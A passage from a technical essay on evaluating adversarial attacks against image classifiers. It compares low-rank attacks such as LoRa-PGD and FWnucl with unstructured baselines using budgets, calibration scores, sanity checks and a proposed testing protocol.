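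Cinà and colleagues allow every attack 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. They count passes rather than steps because some attacks use several passes per step or restart many times. Even under this limit, versions of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. With an ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, but another library's version scored about 26% because it used five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget, two versions with different losses scored 95.9% and 36.2%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which is another reason to compare LoRa-PGD with a better baseline than the PGD used in its experiments.

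A cap on computation can penalise an attack that searches slowly but would eventually do well. Running the attack for longer shows whether this matters. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks of 50 and 200 steps and found only minor differences.

The optimality score covers attacks that share a norm, and it doesn't separate a rank limit from a poor search. Adding a second reference, the best known result among perturbations of rank at most r, would do so:

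LoRa-PGD − best unrestricted = (LoRa-PGD − best at rank r) + (best at rank r − best unrestricted),

where each term is an average norm. If the three averages are 0.70, 0.66 and 0.60, LoRa-PGD's search accounts for 0.04 of the gap and the rank limit for 0.06. These are still estimates, because someone may later find a better attack. If all the available low-rank searches are weak, the rank limit will look more costly than it is.

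Raising the norm budget or the rank limit should never increase the number of images the model still classifies correctly, because the larger set contains every perturbation in the smaller one. If the number does increase, the search was faulty. Researchers can enforce consistency by counting each successful perturbation as a success for every larger set that contains it. The raw scores are still worth publishing, since violations indicate how unreliable the search was.

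The other check is to remove the norm budget, after which almost any attack should succeed. Cinà and colleagues found one implementation that succeeded on only 38% of pictures. A low-rank attack should pass this test too, because adding a large constant to each colour channel is a rank-one change, and clamping then turns the picture into a solid colour. Failure would suggest a fault in the attack unless the model gave the correct label to every such solid colour.

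### One budget or a whole curve

A shared norm budget is the right choice for a defender who wants to know whether a model resists perturbations of that size. It doesn't show which attack is stronger in general, because LoRa-PGD is weaker than PGD at equal ℓ2 norm but stronger at equal nuclear norm. A single budget can also be too large to reveal a difference between two attacks, which is why PGD and LoRa-PGD tie on the standard ImageNet model.

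Plotting accuracy over a range of budgets avoids this problem and shows how much extra norm the weaker attack needs. The ResNet-18 used earlier as a stand-in for Rice 2020 lost 28.4 points of accuracy when PGD's ℓ2 budget doubled from 0.5 to 1. At that rate, LoRa-PGD would need roughly 17% more norm to make up its deficit on Rice 2020 at a tenth of the maximum rank, and 5% more at half. These estimates are rough because the slope comes from a different model and a different attack.

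The median size of a successful perturbation is a common summary, but it describes only one point on the curve. An attack that needs norms of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on three inputs has the same median as one that needs 0.1, 0.5 and 5, although the second attack's results vary far more and its norm of 5 may indicate a failed search.

The horizontal axis still has to use some norm. Kazemi and colleagues plot CIFAR-10 accuracy against FWnucl's nuclear-norm radius for different numbers of steps, without an unstructured attack for comparison. Measuring the nuclear norms of existing PGD perturbations and adding them to the plot wouldn't be enough, because PGD isn't designed to keep the nuclear norm small.

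### Budgets of equal difficulty

Kang and colleagues match attack budgets by how well a model can learn to resist the attacks. For an attack A of size ε, they train several models on A and define the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), as the highest accuracy any of them keeps under that attack. All the models have the same design, which is a ResNet-50 in the main tests on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives sizes in intensity levels out of 255 and accuracies in per cent.

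| | 1st size | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Sum of ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | |
| ATA for ℓ∞ | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 362.8 |
| ℓ2 size | 150 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 | |
| ATA for ℓ2 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 | 72.6 | 59.1 | 19.9 | 399.7 |

The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of another model is

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of its accuracies under A at the six sizes) / (sum of the six ATA values).

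A model with accuracies of 80, 75, 60, 40, 15 and 5% at the six ℓ∞ sizes has a total of 275 and a UAR of 100 × 275/362.8, or 75.8. The same accuracies against ℓ2 attacks would give a UAR of only 68.8, because models trained on the ℓ2 attacks keep more accuracy than models trained on the ℓ∞ attacks.

The table can also be used to match perturbation sizes across norms by the accuracy that remains. A trained model keeps 66.9% accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8. By interpolation, it would keep the same accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of size about 1,650. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3,100, nearly twice as much, so two budgets that are equally hard for the defender can have very different ℓ2 norms.

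Kang and colleagues choose the sizes for each attack by starting with one at which an adversarially trained model is almost as accurate as an ordinary model is on clean pictures. They double the size until the adversarially trained model falls below 25% accuracy or the pictures begin to confuse people. From this range, they select the six sizes whose ATA values are closest to those for ℓ∞. The range must be wide because a model can appear robust only at small sizes. For example, one model trained on ℓ2 perturbations seemed to resist an attack that warps the picture until the warping became stronger.

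Attacks are sometimes poorly matched. At the largest size, trained models keep 64.7% accuracy against an attack that adds artificial fog, compared with 12.9% against an ℓ∞ attack.

A researcher could compute separate ATA values for each rank limit of a low-rank attack. With five rank limits and six sizes, this would take about 30 training runs, and the researcher could then compare ranks at sizes that are equally hard to resist. But the calibration would also depend on search quality. A weak search leaves accuracy high, so the constraint set seems easier to resist than it is, and training that fails for technical reasons has the opposite effect. Every training run and test would need to use the same strong search.

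A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, replaces UAR with a simpler score called UA2. It averages a model's accuracy over eight attacks, each at one fixed size, without dividing by a trained model's accuracy. Each attack's budget limits how much it can change hidden settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes or the shape of wood-grain rings. These budgets have no common unit, so the balance between the attacks depends on the sizes Kaufmann and colleagues chose.

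### Volume

Researchers who certify regions of different shapes sometimes compare them by volume, which works even when one region is long and thin and the other is round. But volumes in thousands of dimensions are hard to interpret. For a 32 by 32 colour picture, an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.84 has the same volume as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Reducing the ℓ2 radius to the usual 0.5 shrinks the volume by a factor of roughly 10^700. It makes more sense to compare the radii of balls with equal volume.

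Volume is useless for comparing attacks under an exact rank limit. A 32 by 32 channel of rank at most 16 has 768 free parameters in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so the set of such channels has zero volume, like a flat sheet in three dimensions. The volume is also zero for every other rank limit from 1 to 31, whatever the norm budget. Including all points within a small distance of the set would give it a positive volume, but the result would depend on the distance chosen.

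A nuclear-norm ball has positive volume, but all of it comes from full-rank matrices. FWnucl's perturbations are nearly rank one, so the volume describes a part of the ball that the attack hardly uses.

### What people can see

For attackers who want to avoid notice, perturbations could instead be compared at equal visibility. Existing human studies mostly test whether an image keeps its meaning. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this in a human study at the medium attack sizes used for their main score. An image with added snow can pass such a test even though everyone can see the snow. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) notes that most research on unforeseen attacks concerns imperceptible changes, although visible ones can also be adversarial.

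A detection study would suit low-rank attacks better. Viewers would see an original and its perturbed version side by side and pick the altered one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researcher would increase the norm until viewers were right 75% of the time, repeat this for each rank, and compare the attacks' success at those norms. Distinguishing 75% from 65% reliably takes about 330 independent judgements per attack. The results would hold only for similar screens, viewing times and pictures, and would matter little for a system that no person watches.

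Kazemi and colleagues hope that people will mistake low-rank changes for natural blur. To test this, a researcher would have to show viewers pictures one at a time, including some with real blur, and ask whether someone has tampered with each one.

### Averages and worst cases

When a test includes several constraint sets, the researcher has to combine the results. An average suits a defender who expects each attack equally often, but it can hide a complete failure against one of them. The figures below, in per cent, come from Kaufmann and colleagues.

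| Model | Average over eight attacks (UA2) | Lowest accuracy under one attack |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, a large vision transformer | 27.7 | 14.2 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on ℓ∞ perturbations | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 perturbations | 13.9 | 0.3 |

ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely against one attack, which alters the image's JPEG encoding. An attacker who knows this has no reason to use the other seven. An average also gives extra weight to similar attacks. If a test suite included LoRa-PGD at five ranks, one weakness could count five times.

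The worst-case score is the share of pictures that survive every attack. It can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, but it may be much lower if the attacks succeed on different pictures. Based on the published totals for PGD and LoRa-PGD at half the maximum rank on Rice 2020, the share that survives both could be anywhere from 40.9% to 69.8%. It is probably near the top of that range because the attacks are so similar.

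Worst-case scores also depend heavily on the attack with the loosest budget. If a suite combines an ℓ2 attack of norm 0.5 with FWnucl at radius 3, FWnucl will determine nearly every result. The worst-case score is therefore not very informative unless the budgets are calibrated first.

Recent evaluations still use different measures. Liu and colleagues (2026) report median ℓ2 distances and accuracy within a fixed distance, while Wu and colleagues report accuracy under AutoAttack at standard budgets. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), which covers tabular data rather than images, combines two error rates adjusted for perturbation size with the overall loss of performance to give one score from 0 to 100. Models scoring above 80 count as "very robust". In the standard version, the score averages over all attack methods, so, like UA2, it can hide a single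 damaging attack.

### A protocol for low-rank attacks

A convincing test of a low-rank attack would include these steps:

1. **Search each rank limit in at least two ways.** LoRa-PGD and a version of APGD that truncates after every step would be a reasonable pair. Give each about 100 steps and several starts, and keep the best result for each picture.
2. **Measure the final perturbation.** After clamping and rounding, record its ℓ2 norm, largest pixel change, nuclear norm, rank and effective rank. State whether the nuclear norm is a sum or an average over channels.
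3. **Run a matched unstructured attack for each norm.** Give AutoAttack the ℓ2 norm of each low-rank perturbation as its budget, and then its largest pixel change. For the nuclear norm, use a method designed for that ball, with no rank limit.
4. **Plot accuracy against budget for several ranks.** Include full rank, using the same algorithm as for the lower ranks. The gap between that curve and AutoAttack's gives an estimate of the algorithm's search error.
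5. **Publish the result for every picture.** This shows how many pictures only the low-rank attack breaks.

The third step needs software that accepts a different budget for each picture. Among the libraries Cinà and colleagues tested, only AdvLib supported this for fixed-budget attacks.

Rounding in the second step can affect the number of changed pixels as well as the norms. On ImageNet, Kazemi and colleagues count almost 11 times as many changed pixels for PGD as for FWnucl at radius 1. Low-rank patterns seldom contain many exact zeros, so the count probably leaves out very small changes, and a different cut-off would give a different ratio.

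The low-rank searches would be practical on CIFAR-10. Running two 100-step algorithms at six ranks and five budgets would take 6,000 steps per picture for a single start. Based on the timings Savostianova and colleagues report for the Wang 2023 model, 1,000 pictures would take about an hour and a half on one A100 processor, with most of that time spent on singular value decompositions.

The next table compares the published tests of LoRa-PGD and FWnucl with this protocol. The FWnucl column combines the preprints and the journal version.

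| Control | LoRa-PGD | FWnucl |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured attack at equal ℓ2 norm | Yes | Close, but not matched |
| Unstructured attack at equal ℓ∞ norm | No | No |
| Unstructured attack at equal nuclear norm | Yes, but designed for ℓ2 | Nearly equal at one budget, but designed for ℓ2 |
| Norms of the perturbations | Fixed before clamping | Mean ℓ2 and nuclear norms |
| Rank after clamping | No | No |
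| Strongest unstructured baseline | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
| Several budgets | No, one ℓ2 budget per dataset | Yes |
| Several rank limits | Yes, 10% to 50% of the maximum | No |
| Visibility test with independent viewers | No | No |

Each of the two sets of experiments covers some of what the other leaves out. Adding AutoAttack and a range of ℓ2 budgets to the LoRa-PGD experiments would fill the most important gaps, and the models, code and rank limits needed to do this already exist.
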